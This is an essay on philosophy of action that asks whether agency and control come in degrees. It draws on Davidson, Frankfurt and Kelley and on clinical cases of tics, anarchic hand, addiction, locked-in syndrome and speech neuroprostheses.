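# Degrees of agency and the measurement of control

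## What are agency and control, and what would it mean for them to come in degrees?

In philosophy, an agent is something with the capacity to act, as opposed to something to which events merely happen. Agency is that capacity, although the word can also mean its exercise, which is the main sense in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry. The usual illustration is the difference between a wink and an eye twitch. The anthropologist Geertz, in *Thick Description*, retells the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's version, in which two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one in an involuntary twitch and the other to signal to a friend. The movements are identical, so nobody could tell them apart by looking, but only the boy who signalled acted.

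The boy who winks has an aim, which is whatever he is trying to bring about, and probably an intention, which is a settled commitment to bringing it about. His eyelid does what he is trying to make it do, and not by accident. Control is an agent's power to make what happens match its aims in this non-accidental way. Some people have more control than others. A small child who tries to wink, for example, often shuts both eyes. This raises the question of whether agency also comes in degrees, and whether anyone can measure it. The answers affect how much to blame people who act with weakened control, and what a treatment for them should try to restore. They also affect which animals, groups and machines count as agents.

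### What makes a movement an action

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, the most widely accepted answer is a certain kind of cause. On the causal theory of action, the arm's rising is an action because the agent's own mental states caused it in the right way. If someone tickles a sleeper, the sleeper's arm may rise just as far, but no desire or intention of his caused it to rise.

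Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in 1963. He held that a person acts intentionally only if a "primary reason" causes what she does. A primary reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone who flips a switch might want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson argued that reasons must be causes because a person can have several reasons for an action but act on only some of them. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a cream soda, and believes the barber sells it, but that is not why he went. The trip would make sense given either desire. Davidson thought the difference could be explained only if the wish for a haircut caused the trip and the wish for a soda did not.

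Most later causal theorists put an intention between the reason and the movement, because a person can want clean teeth and know that this takes a dentist, but not set out to see one. The words "in the right way" exclude accidental cases, such as an intention that produces the intended movement only by making the agent's hands shake.

The theory began with adult humans who act for reasons. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that taking intentional action as the starting point makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. The entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the examples of a cat pouncing on a mouse and an infant reaching for a toy. Both behave purposefully, but it is much less clear whether either has intentions in the strict philosophical sense.

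Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) argues, against causal theorists, that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it while it occurs, not on its history. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes the paper at length and defends this idea. Frankfurt began from purposive behaviour, meaning behaviour whose course would adjust to make up for interference. Such behaviour is an action when the person makes the adjustments. A pupil's widening as the light fades is purposive but not an action, because a mechanism in the eye makes the adjustments.

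Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never intervenes. The car's movement is still under his guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so "more or less effectively".

Di Nucci thinks these two views are very far apart. He argues that the freak cases strike people as non-actions because they lack control, and that a theory based only on causal history leaves control out. He concedes that this intuition does not prove his point, since a causal theory might account for control in its own terms. Several causal theories have tried to do so. In Kieran Setiya's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire causes the behaviour and then continues to guide it towards its object. A causal theorist who accepts this is close to Frankfurt, and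 the remaining dispute is over whether guidance requires mental causes.

Very quick actions are a problem for the view that action requires guidance. In *A Control Theory of Action*, the philosopher Kelley contrasts a leopard, which guides its attack from start to finish, with a frog, which catches a fly by something more like pointing and shooting. If the frog acts, then not every action requires readiness to correct the movement along the way.

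Kelley proposes that an action is a movement that the mover controls. On her account, control requires that the controller aim at the movement, that the match between aim and movement be no accident, and that the controller's aim help explain why it is no accident. If a driver decides to turn the wheel left and a gust of wind immediately turns it for her, the movement matches her aim only by luck. If someone hears his stomach gurgle and resolves to digest his lunch, he will dependably succeed, but his resolution doesn't help explain why. When the explanation lies mostly outside the agent, in a machine or another person, Kelley adds that the agent must be using that outside help as a means. She offers this as a theory of actions that succeed by the agent's own standards, so it doesn't cover acid "acting" on metal.

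A single movement can be described in many ways, and an agent may control it under only some of those descriptions. A basketball player who misses a free throw controlled her movement as an attempt at a free throw, but not as a miss. Measuring how much control she had therefore requires specifying what the control was over.

### Having control, using it and feeling it

The coasting driver has control without exercising it. Di Nucci thinks this passive kind of control is logically necessary, because if controlling were always something an agent does, explaining action by control would mean explaining action by action. The example also shows that a record of behaviour may not show whether someone has control. A sleeping driver in the same car on the same hill would follow the same path until something went wrong. The two drivers differ in what would have happened if a dog had run into the road.

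Control over one action is also different from agency over a life. A prisoner walking round an exercise yard controls each step as well as anybody does, but controls very little about the coming year. Michael Bratman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, writes about self-governance, the broader kind of agency. He ties it to policies a person keeps over time about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. He and others have complained that the causal theory leaves out self-governance. Alfred Mele replies, rightly it seems, that the theory is about what it takes to perform an intentional action and shouldn't be expected to explain autonomy as well.

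In *Agency*, Krause denies that agency reduces to intentional choice and control over action. She says it is a common mistake to think that people have more agency the closer they come to spontaneous, self-generated action. If she is right, even a perfect measure of control over actions would not measure agency in this wider sense.

A general ability differs from the ability to do something on a particular occasion. Kelley describes a player who can make a free throw in colder air, when a bit more tired, indoors or outdoors. If somebody ties her hands, she keeps that general ability but cannot make a free throw until they untie her. A season's success rate is good evidence of her general ability, but much weaker evidence of whether she could have made one particular shot. Blame often depends on what a person could do on the particular occasion.

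People can also feel in control when they are not. The entry on the sense of agency in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore distinguishes performing an action from feeling in control of its outcome, and both of these from the judgement about responsibility that a person may base on that feeling.

### Four ways a property can relate to degrees

Some properties don't come in degrees. A whole number is either prime or not, and no prime is more prime than another. In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz describe a gradable adjective as one that combines with expressions like "more than" and "slightly" and that corresponds to a property things have in degrees. "Prime" meets neither condition. In less clear cases, fluency in English may not be enough to tell whether an adjective is gradable. Fluent speakers disagree about "conscious", for example. Consciousness researchers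 ask which creatures are more conscious than others, while some philosophers reply that the question makes no sense.

A property can have kinds without having degrees. Red and blue, for example, are kinds of colour, but neither is a larger amount of colour. Kelley thinks control has both kinds and degrees, so a frog's control over its tongue and a pianist's control over her fingers may differ in amount, in kind or in both.

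Height is the simplest kind of graded property. Each person's height is a single number, so we can compare any two people and say how much taller one is than the other.

Whether someone passes an exam depends on their score, but passing doesn't come in degrees. If the pass mark is 50, candidates who score 51 and 90 have both passed, and neither has passed more than the other. Kelley's account of control has this structure. A gymnast gains more control over her backflip with practice, and to say simply that she controls it is to say that she has enough control to meet a threshold. The threshold can change with the context. Suppose an unskilled darts player aims at the bullseye and happens to hit it. On Kelley's view, throwing the dart was an action, but hitting the bullseye was one only in contexts where the threshold is low. A structure like this would allow control to come in degrees while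 "agent" remained an all-or-nothing word.

Physical fitness is measured on several scales, and there is no agreed way to combine them into a total. The philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden make the same point about health, which includes cardiovascular health, freedom from disease and the condition of muscles and bones. Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends somehow on how each does in all these respects. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give democracy as another example, since a country can hold elections and have high turnout while its judges lack independence.

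Who counts as fitter can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose Ann scores 9 for endurance and 4 for strength, and Ben scores 5 and 9. If endurance has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and strength has the remaining 1 − *w*, Ann's total is 4 + 5*w* and Ben's is 9 − 4*w*. Ann is fitter if *w* is greater than 5/9 and Ben is fitter if it is smaller, but the meaning of "fit" doesn't determine *w*. Cara, who scores 9 for endurance and 6 for strength, is fitter than Ann on every weighting that counts strength at all. So some comparisons hold even without agreement on the weights.

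Control may well vary along more than one dimension. One agent might be able to do a single thing in almost any conditions, while another can do many things but only in a few conditions. A single score for how much control each has would have to weight the number of things an agent can do against the range of conditions in which it can do them, even if nobody noticed choosing the weights.

Which pattern fits a property can depend on which theory of that property is correct. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues this about consciousness and adds that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees. Something similar seems true of action. If an action is a movement that the right mental states caused in the right way, then a movement either has that history or lacks it, so action does not obviously come in degrees unless "the right way" does. Frankfurt's account already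 allows for degrees. His driver is in a position to intervene more or less effectively, and would have less guidance over the car with worn brakes than with good ones.

Having blurred borders is different from coming in degrees. Height comes in degrees, and on that scale "at least 180 centimetres tall" marks a sharp border while "tall" marks a blurred one. Blurred borders also occur where there are no degrees. Some ancestors of dogs were neither clearly dogs nor clearly wolves, yet a greyhound is no more a dog than a poodle is. So a borderline case of action would not by itself show that action comes in degrees, and some apparent borderline cases may only be cases that nobody understands yet. Kelley leaves open whether drumming one's fingers is an action. She thinks the answer depends on whether some subconscious aim explains the drumming and whether that aim really belongs to the person,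 and finding out will take both experiments and more philosophy.

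## What is lost when action is impaired?

Control over an action can be divided into five parts: starting a movement, stopping it or holding it back, guiding it while it happens, revising the aim when there is reason to (with behaviour following the revision), and reaching the outcome. Someone reaching for a cup of tea starts moving her arm when she means to, pulls back if the cup is scalding, and steers her hand around a milk jug if a friend slides one into the way. If the friend mentions that the tea is an hour old, she stops wanting it and stops reaching. Most of the time, though, she ends up drinking the tea. Other divisions would also work, but this one is useful because illness and injury can damage one part while leaving others almost untouched, which the terms "in control" and "out of control" describe poorly.

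### Tics

Tourette syndrome begins in childhood and produces tics, which are sudden, repeated movements or sounds such as blinking, shrugging or throat-clearing. A blinking tic falls somewhere between Ryle's voluntary wink and his involuntary twitch. *Convergent Validity of the PUTS*, a study of a questionnaire about tic urges, notes that people can suppress tics for limited periods, unlike the entirely involuntary movements of some other disorders.

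Most people with Tourette syndrome feel a tic coming. This premonitory urge may resemble an itch, a burn or a build-up of tension. Leckman and colleagues found such urges in 95% of 135 patients aged 8 to 71, according to *Non-Motor Aspects of Tic Disorders*. The closest everyday experience is probably a tickle in the throat during a quiet passage at a concert. The listener can hold back the cough, but the tickle gets worse until he coughs, which brings relief. Studies cited in *Premonitory urge in tic disorders*, a 2025 review, show a similar pattern. In one, 97% of 291 adults reported relief after at least one of their tics. In another, of 50 children and adults, 88% said the urge grew stronger if something prevented the tic. Unlike the concertgoer, someone with Tourette syndrome may have to decide many times a day, for years, whether to hold back.

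In two small studies in the same review, 71% and 67% of patients believed that their tics were voluntary responses to urges. A patient may well choose to blink now rather than endure the urge for another minute, and in that sense the blink is her doing. But she didn't choose to have the urge, and she can't simply make it go away.

"Voluntary response to an urge" also does not fit every tic. The 291 adults reported urges for 80% of their complex motor tics but only 67% of their simple ones. Patients first become aware of urges at about the age of ten, on average three years after their tics begin. If young children tic for years without any urge, urges cannot start those tics. But some of that gap may be an artefact, because children aged five to seven are hard to question about inner sensations.

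In tic disorders, the main failure is in starting. A movement, or at least a pressing urge to make one, begins without the person aiming at anything. The person can still hold the movement back for a while, but this takes effort that an observer can't see. *Non-Motor Aspects of Tic Disorders* reports that the urges and the struggle against them may be more debilitating than the tics themselves. Someone who sits still through a half-hour appointment may be working hard the whole time, yet an observer who only counted her tics would conclude that her control was effortless. A single count is also unreliable because tics come in bouts over short periods and wax and wane over longer ones, as *Putting the Pieces Together in Gilles de la Tourette Syndrome* describes. A quiet half-hour may just fall between bouts.

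Training can restore some of the missing control. In behavioural therapy for tics, patients learn to notice the urge early and then make a movement that is incompatible with the tic, such as slow breathing in place of a throat-clearing noise, until the urge passes. Piacentini, Woods, Scahill and colleagues tested this in *Behavior Therapy for Children With Tourette Disorder* (2010), a randomised trial with 126 children aged 9 to 17. Over ten weeks, scores on a standard 50-point severity scale fell from 24.7 to 17.1 in the therapy group and from 24.6 to 21.1 in a comparison group that received support and education. Raters who didn't know which treatment a child had received judged 52.5% of the therapy group much improved or better, against 18.5% of the comparison group. The therapy seems to work by strengthening a part of control that the children already had. But their severity scores were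 still about two thirds of what they had been, so the trial doesn't show that people with tics could stop if they only learned how.

### Anarchic hand

People can usually delay a tic, but those with anarchic hand, a rare result of brain damage, often cannot delay or stop what the affected hand does, even though its movements look purposeful. *Structural connectivity in a paediatric case of anarchic hand syndrome* describes a fifteen-year-old girl whose head injury in a road accident damaged her corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. She went home after five weeks, apparently well recovered, but then had trouble letting go of a telephone with her left hand. A week later she picked up a ham in a supermarket with both hands, could not get the left one to release it, and had to buy it. When she tried to open a door with her right hand, her left hand would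 shut it.

Healthy people also do things with their hands without much conscious control. Someone deep in conversation may find that she has eaten half a bowl of crisps without ever deciding to. But she can stop once she notices, whereas the girl could not stop even though she knew she was holding the ham.

*Sense of agency in health and disease*, a review, stresses that the movements appear goal-directed rather than random. They also seem sensitive to what is around the hand, and may even respond to spoken commands. But the patient lacks the sense of having willed the movement or of being able to stop it. Frankfurt's example of purposive movement that the person doesn't guide was that of the pupil of the eye, and anarchic hand suggests that something as complicated as shutting a door can be another example. On any of the accounts in the previous section, the girl did not shut the door, because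 she had no intention of shutting it, she wasn't guiding the hand, and the movement matched no aim of hers.

One patient in the review is harder to classify. He said that his hand seemed to anticipate his intentions, making a movement before he felt the desire to make it. His hand did what he wanted, but the desire came too late to explain the movement. His case is much like that of Kelley's driver with the gust of wind.

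In anarchic hand, the person's other movements often still feel intended and voluntary, and most patients recognise the hand as their own. In alien hand syndrome, strictly defined, the limb may feel foreign, although many writers use the two names interchangeably. Anarchic hand also differs from the delusions of control in schizophrenia, discussed in a later section, in which people believe that somebody else is producing their movements. Patients can have trouble starting movements as well as stopping them. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection*, a 2021 case study, lists an inability to carry out motor commands among the typical signs.

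Patients with alien hand syndrome recover some control by physically restraining the hand, with uneven results. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* tabulates cases that include a 73-year-old woman who sat on her right hand to keep it out of the way and another patient who held the right hand with the left and hid it under a blanket. Restraint matters because the hand can do harm. *Alien Hand*, a 2025 review, collects reports of patients choking themselves, reaching for scissors and struggling for control of a steering wheel while driving.

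### Addiction

An anarchic hand acts against the person's intentions, but someone who relapses into drinking intentionally walks to the shop, picks a bottle and pays for it. If addiction involves a loss of control, it must be a different kind of loss, and some philosophers and economists deny that addiction involves any.

People with addictions can sometimes resist their desire for drugs, so the old view that such desires are irresistible is false if taken literally. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, introduce the idea that addicts act under a compulsion with a remark William James apparently quoted from an alcoholic, who said he could not help crossing a room under cannon fire to reach a keg of rum. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, people with addictions don't take drugs with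 a police officer standing beside them, and many turn drugs down in return for quite modest rewards. Burdman (2021), in *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction*, adds that heavy smokers get through flights without smoking, and that some addicts put themselves through withdrawal so that a smaller and cheaper dose will work again.

Contingency management uses this sensitivity to incentives as a treatment. Patients give regular urine samples and earn a reward for each one that shows no drugs. Higgins, Budney, Bickel and colleagues tried it with 40 people dependent on cocaine in *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* (1994). All the patients received counselling, and half could also earn vouchers. The longest unbroken stretch without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks for those with vouchers and 6.0 weeks for those without. Petry, Peirce,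 Stitzer and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2005, with 415 users of cocaine and other stimulants at eight clinics. Patients in the prize group earned chances to win prizes by giving clean samples, and 18.7% of them stayed abstinent for all twelve weeks, compared with 4.9% of patients in usual care.

A fourfold difference is hard to explain if the desires were irresistible. But in the same trial, more than four fifths of the prize group failed to abstain for twelve weeks in a row, although they could earn a reward at every test. About half the group had left treatment by then, and nobody knows how many of those who left were using. Even so, one wouldn't expect this result from people who could stop whenever it became worth their while.

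A typical attempt to quit a drug lasts days or weeks before regular use resumes, and people go through the cycle many times, often while paying for treatment and attending meetings several times a week. In *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, Noggle (2016) discusses a drinker who relapsed after six months sober, which is too late for withdrawal to explain. Holton and Berridge argue that people return to a drug long after withdrawal is over, even when they see nothing good in it.

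Burdman begins *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction* with a case from Buenos Aires. In February 2022, nearly a hundred people there used cocaine from a contaminated batch, and 24 of them died. Three survivors were back in hospital the day after their discharge because they had used what was left of the batch. Their histories are private, but Burdman assumes they were addicted. He is puzzled less by their failure to resist the desire than by the fact that they still had it. Ordinary desires fade when a person comes to disapprove of them or when satisfying them goes badly. Burdman imagines a man who loved hunting as a boy, came to think it wrong, and after a while no longer felt like going. Similarly, someone who gives up wine for January may find that the evening wish for a glass fades by the third week. In severe addiction, desires often don't fade this way and keep coming back, sometimes many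 times a day. Burdman calls such desires recalcitrant.

### Ninety-nine per cent reliable

The central idea of Chandra Sripada's *Addiction and Fallibility* (2018) is that a recurring desire can defeat a person who is good at resisting it. According to Storrs-Fox's *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (2023), Sripada starts from the observation that nearly everything people do, including making a decision, depends on a long sequence of small cognitive steps. Systems over which the person has little control carry out many of these steps, and neural noise or a badly timed lapse of attention can cause an error in one. Such an error can make a tennis player hit a serve slightly too hard, or make a person act on an urge they are trying to resist.

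Laboratory tasks make the general claim plausible. In the Stroop task, people see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink, which means overriding the habit of reading. They typically get 5 to 10% of trials wrong. Paying them for accuracy lowers the error rate, but *The Fallibility Paradox* (2019), also by Sripada, notes that virtually nobody gets through a long session without a mistake, whatever the incentive. His example is a woman who cares a great deal about doing well and makes four errors in 1,000 trials, so she is 99.6% reliable on any one trial. If her errors are independent, her chance of a perfect session is 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%.

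The same arithmetic applies to urges, so someone can have near-perfect control over each urge and still have poor control over a month. If she resists each urge with probability *p*, and the urges are independent, her chance of resisting *n* in a row is *p* to the power *n*. When *p* is 0.99 and *n* is 100, that chance is about 0.37, and she is more likely than not to have failed by the 69th urge. With 30 urges a day, she reaches the hundredth on the fourth day, which is roughly when many attempts to quit do fail. Even if she failed only once in a thousand urges, she would have only a 41% chance of getting through a 30-day month. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and 0.99 is only an illustration.

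The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of whether a person can control what he does. If changing his incentives would change his behavior, then he was able to act differently all along and preferred not to. A gun to the head would stop someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder from washing his hands, so by this test he washes them because he prefers to. Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, replies that the gun tests only one urge on one extraordinary occasion, while the disorder consists of hundreds of urges on ordinary occasions. This difference explains why evidence about incentives and evidence about relapse seem to conflict.

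That seems right about guns, but contingency management is harder for him to explain, because its rewards continue for weeks. The model can accommodate it if rewards make resistance somewhat more reliable, as they do in the Stroop task. If rewards cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through 100 urges rises from 37% to 61%. Halving the number of urges at the original failure rate has almost the same effect. In the model, a drinker can therefore improve the odds either by avoiding the pub, which reduces the number of urges, or by learning to refuse a drink, which lowers the failure rate.

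Sripada also distinguishes fallibility from a second way of failing, which he calls cumulative burden. Each urge to wash may be easy to resist, but resisting is unpleasant and uses up attention needed for other things, and after months of it the person gives way. A slip due to fallibility can happen without this history, even to someone who is fresh and finds resisting easy. Holding back tics looks much more like cumulative burden, since the discomfort builds until the tic comes. Addiction plausibly involves both fallibility and cumulative burden.

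### Are the urges independent?

They almost certainly aren't, and departures from independence push the 37% in different directions.

Burdman notes that repeatedly exercising self-control may deplete it, and that constant craving draws attention to reasons to take the drug. If the chance of resisting fell steadily from 99% at the first urge to 97% at the hundredth, the chance of resisting all hundred would be about 13%.

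When failures cluster in bad spells, more weeks pass without any. Suppose a person resists every urge in half of her weeks and only 98% of them in the other half, perhaps because of trouble at work. Her average is 99%. If a week contains 100 urges and we don't know which kind of week it is, her chance of resisting them all is about 57%, compared with about 37% if she resisted 99% every week. In a bad week, however, her chance is only 13%, so the average describes neither kind of week. Knowing what brings on the bad weeks would be more useful for planning treatment.

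A deeper difficulty with treating a relapse as a slip is that a relapse can take several steps. An error on the Stroop task is over in under a second, whereas a relapse may involve finding money, calling a dealer and crossing town. Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, observes that many lapses take planning. If a person had an independent 99% chance of catching herself at each of five steps, she would complete all five about once in ten billion attempts, so something must connect the steps.

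Levy argues that her judgement has changed. In an earlier paper, *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, he claims that cues associated with the drug can lead people to switch from judging that they should abstain to judging that they should use, perhaps just this once, and that they can later switch back. He admits that the neuroscience is somewhat speculative, but the pattern is familiar. In *Addiction as a Disorder of Self-Control*, Henden describes a drinker who resolves to stay at home but changes his mind as evening approaches. By the time he sets out, he is acting in line with his judgement and competently carrying out his revised aim, though he will regret it the next morning.

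If many relapses happen this way, the number of urges resisted is the wrong measure, or at least not the only one needed. *No evidence for a reciprocal relationship between daily self-control failures*, a longitudinal study from 2024, found that in some self-control failures people had not tried to resist, and that the desires in those cases were more often potentially addictive. A single probability of resisting doesn't distinguish these cases from those in which people tried hard and failed. Sripada's model can probably account for them by placing the failure earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has since proposed that people with addictions are unreliable at spotting distorted thoughts, such as the thought that they cannot cope without a drink. The multiplication would then apply to thoughts, and one unnoticed distortion early in the evening could explain everything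 that follows, without five separate failures on the way to the dealer.

Others locate the main problem in the desire. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* accepts that drugs may weaken self-control, but maintains that addictive urges come primarily from intense "wanting", which repeated drug use strengthens. Dill and Holton, in *The Addict in Us All*, doubt that self-control is broken, because that would make people with addictions short-sighted about everything, and they aren't. People surveyed about their cravings rarely rate them near the top of the scale, which is evidence against the emphasis on intensity. But, as Burdman allows, a desire can motivate someone more strongly than its felt intensity suggests, so moderate ratings don't settle the matter. The fallibility model requires only that the urges are numerous and that resistance sometimes fails, and is neutral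 about whether the failures come from strong urges, weak resistance or both.

People with an addiction can still start and guide their actions, often impressively, and can stop for an hour or an afternoon. They lose control over stopping for long periods, when their resolve doesn't hold, or over revising their desires, when a desire doesn't fade even though they have every reason to want it gone. Burdman also counts a lack of opportunities as a loss of control in its own right. A homeless person with no prospect of housing has fewer ways to act on a decision to stop than someone with a job and a family.

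### Locked-in paralysis

Locked-in syndrome takes away the parts of control that addiction leaves intact. It usually follows damage to the brainstem that cuts off the brain's signals to nearly every muscle. The person is awake and can usually think, remember and decide much as before, but most patients can only blink and move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) in this state. He composed, revised and memorized each passage, then dictated it by blinking his left eye when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted.

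Jean-Dominique Bauby could write a book by blinking an eyelid, as long as someone sat beside him reciting the alphabet. He planned and revised as a healthy author does when dictating a letter, but he could express less of it, and more slowly. He could start almost no movements, but he precisely controlled the ones he did start. His blinks were about as clear a case of action as there could be, although a stranger might have taken any one of them for a twitch.

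A speech brain-computer interface turns a person's attempts to speak into words. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Card and colleagues implanted 256 electrodes in the part of a man's brain that controls the muscles of speech. He was 45 and had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He could not move his limbs usefully, and hardly anyone understood his speech. When he tries to speak, a computer estimates from the brain signals which speech sounds he is attempting, and language models assemble the sounds into likely words. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system soon got 97.5% of them right, and he conversed at about 32 words a minute. *Long-term Independent Use of an Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface for Speech and Cursor Control* (2025), also by Card and colleagues, reports on nearly two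 years of use at home. His average had risen to 56 words a minute, compared with around 160 in ordinary conversation, and the error rate in formal tests was below 1%. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job.

Language models choose among candidates, which raises the question of how far these are his words. Kelley's condition on outside help seems to give the right answer. The machine explains much of the match between what he intends to say and what appears on the screen, but he is using it as a means, and his attempts to speak determine its input. A system that composed fluent sentences from hardly any signal would fail the condition, even if he were pleased with the result.

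Text that appears after a delay gives a speaker little chance to guide his speech as it comes out. *An Instantaneous Voice-Synthesis Neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar et al., 2025) describes a decoder that turned the same man's attempts to speak into a synthetic voice almost immediately, so that he could hear himself, stress a particular word, raise his pitch for a question and sing short melodies. Listeners who had no list of possible sentences to choose from understood only a little over half of the words. For now, the voice lets him guide his speech better but is less accurate than the text.

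The benefits shrink as paralysis becomes total. Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) worked with a man who had lost even reliable eye movements, so no observer could have seen any sign of control in him. He then learned to raise and lower the pitch of a tone by changing the activity of cells in his motor cortex, and used the tone to choose letters by answering yes or no. He spelled about one letter a minute and made requests about his care and food.

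### The conditions compared

The table shows typical cases, and its entries cover only the behaviour that each condition affects, since most people with tics or an anarchic hand control their other movements normally. Adding up the failures in each row would be misleading, because locked-in paralysis leaves revising intact but takes away far more of what a person can do in a day than tics usually do. Which condition involves the greater loss of control depends partly on which parts of control matter most, and for what.

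| Condition | Starting | Stopping | Guiding | Revising | Reaching the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tics | Urges and tics begin unbidden | Works for a while, at a growing cost | Largely intact | Judging the tic pointless doesn't remove the urge | Tics interrupt tasks, though they usually bring relief |
| Anarchic hand | The hand moves without an intention, and sometimes won't move with one | Fails, except by restraining the hand | Continues, but the person isn't doing it | A change of mind has little effect on the hand | The two hands may work against each other |
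| Addiction | Intact | Works for most single urges, often fails over weeks | Intact, including complex plans | Resolve gives way, or the desire outlasts it | Short-term aims succeed, lasting abstinence often doesn't |
| Locked-in paralysis | Fails for nearly all muscles | Little movement is left to stop | Survives in the eyes and eyelids | Intact | Depends on helpers and devices |
| Severe paralysis with a speech interface | Restored for words | Restored for words | Partly restored by an instant voice | Intact | Good for conversation, unchanged for bodily movement |

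## Is agency itself graded, or only the control an agent has?

There is a quick argument that agency comes in degrees. Nothing has agency without some control over what it does, and control comes in degrees, as tics and addiction show.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Passing an exam requires marks, and marks come in degrees, but passing doesn't. Other arguments of this form do have true conclusions. A hot day must have a temperature, temperature comes in degrees, and some hot days are hotter than others. Whether agency is graded therefore depends on whether "agency" works like "passing" or like "hot".

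The premises imply only that there is no agency without control. Reaching the conclusion requires a further premise, most obviously that, above the minimum, whoever has more control has more agency. This would repair the argument, but it is so close to the conclusion that it needs support of its own. Someone could support it by claiming that "agency" and "control" are two names for one quantity, but then the argument would be largely unnecessary.

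The answer also depends on whether "agency" means the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. One person may have a greater capacity to act than another even if nothing she does is more fully an action than anything the other person does. Most of the philosophers below are arguing about the exercise of the capacity, and specifically about whether one piece of behaviour can be more fully an action than another.

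### Kelley's three conditions

Kelley's theory might supply the missing premise because it combines graded control with a threshold for action. She defines action as movement that the mover controls. By "movement" she means any change in an individual's body or mind, so making a decision can count as a movement. Control over a movement requires three things.

The aim condition is that the agent aims at the movement, under some description, while it is going on. To aim at something is to represent it in a favourable way or as something to bring about. The representation must belong to the agent and not merely to some part of her, but it needn't be conscious. A pianist playing the *Moonlight Sonata* doesn't know the exact path of her fourth finger, but her motor system represents it. Kelley counts the path among the pianist's aims because the motor system represents it in the service of her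 intention to play the piece. Kelley doesn't settle what, in general, makes a representation belong to someone.

Under the modal condition, the match between aim and movement must not be a matter of luck. "Modal" here means having to do with what would or could have happened. An agent has control only if the movement would still have matched the aim in enough cases where the circumstances or the aim were slightly different. The threshold for control is the point at which there are enough such cases.

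The explanatory condition requires that the agent's aim help explain the match and that, if the explanation lies mostly outside her, she be using that outside help as a means. Kelley illustrates the second requirement with a mind-reading doctor. A patient forms the intention to kick her leg. The doctor detects this, wants to oblige, and immediately taps her knee with a hammer, so skilfully that he would have succeeded despite all sorts of obstacles. The patient's aim is dependably met, partly because she had it, but the doctor controls the kick and she doesn't. Had she known about him and intended to kick by way of his hammer, they would both have controlled it, though in different ways and to different degrees.

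An agent can meet each condition in more than one way, so control varies along three dimensions: the kind of aim, the kind of protection against luck, and the kind of explanation. Kelley compares this with colour, which varies in hue, brightness and saturation. She uses the comparison to accommodate theories that usually compete, each of which she thinks describes a real kind of action. Davidson's theory describes movements caused by beliefs and desires, Bratman's describes movements sustained by plans, and Frankfurt's describes movements kept on course by some mechanism.

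This kind of variety doesn't itself involve degrees. They enter Kelley's theory through the amount of control an agent has, as an example from Davidson shows. A climber intends to drop his partner, and the intention unnerves him so much that his hands shake and he drops his partner. Philosophers usually treat this as a mishap that happens to match an intention. Kelley thinks the climber controlled the drop to some small degree, because he would have lost his nerve in many similar situations, and if he had intended to hold on, he would have. Whether this makes the drop an action depends on how much control an action requires.

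The theory doesn't imply that a movement far above the threshold is more of an action than one just above it, so it doesn't supply the missing premise.

### The steady player and the versatile player

Kelley distinguishes two ways in which success can be more than luck. Robustness is the extent to which an agent would still achieve the same aim if circumstances were somewhat different. Content sensitivity is the extent to which her behaviour would have followed a different aim if she had had one.

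Kelley imagines two basketball players who have each just made a free throw. One, the steady player, would also have made it in a wide range of other conditions. The other, the versatile player, could have dropped the ball cleanly through the net, banked it off the backboard, or bounced it in off the front rim or the top of the hoop, but only in very precise circumstances, and a change in the air would ruin all her shots. In a grid with a row for each aim and a column for each set of circumstances, the steady player would succeed in most of one row and the versatile player in most of one column. Kelley holds that both have significant control over the free throw.

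Kelley argues that the versatile player's flexibility is a clear sign of control in her actual circumstances, so it would be misleading to conclude from her very low robustness that she has very little control. That seems right about the shot she has just made. But a coach picking a team for a season of draughty gyms would still choose the steady player, so the value of the versatile player's kind of control depends on how often the right circumstances occur.

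The two properties need different tests. To test robustness, we keep the aim fixed, vary the circumstances and count the successes. This gives a success rate, the measure that the philosopher Joshua Shepherd builds on. Feedback also improves robustness, because someone who can see an error developing and correct it will succeed in circumstances where she would otherwise have failed. To test content sensitivity, we keep the circumstances fixed, vary the aim and count the different outcomes the agent can produce on request. Neither test can replace the other. Making a hundred free throws in a row would be good evidence of the steady player's robustness, but it wouldn't show whether she could have hit the front rim on purpose.

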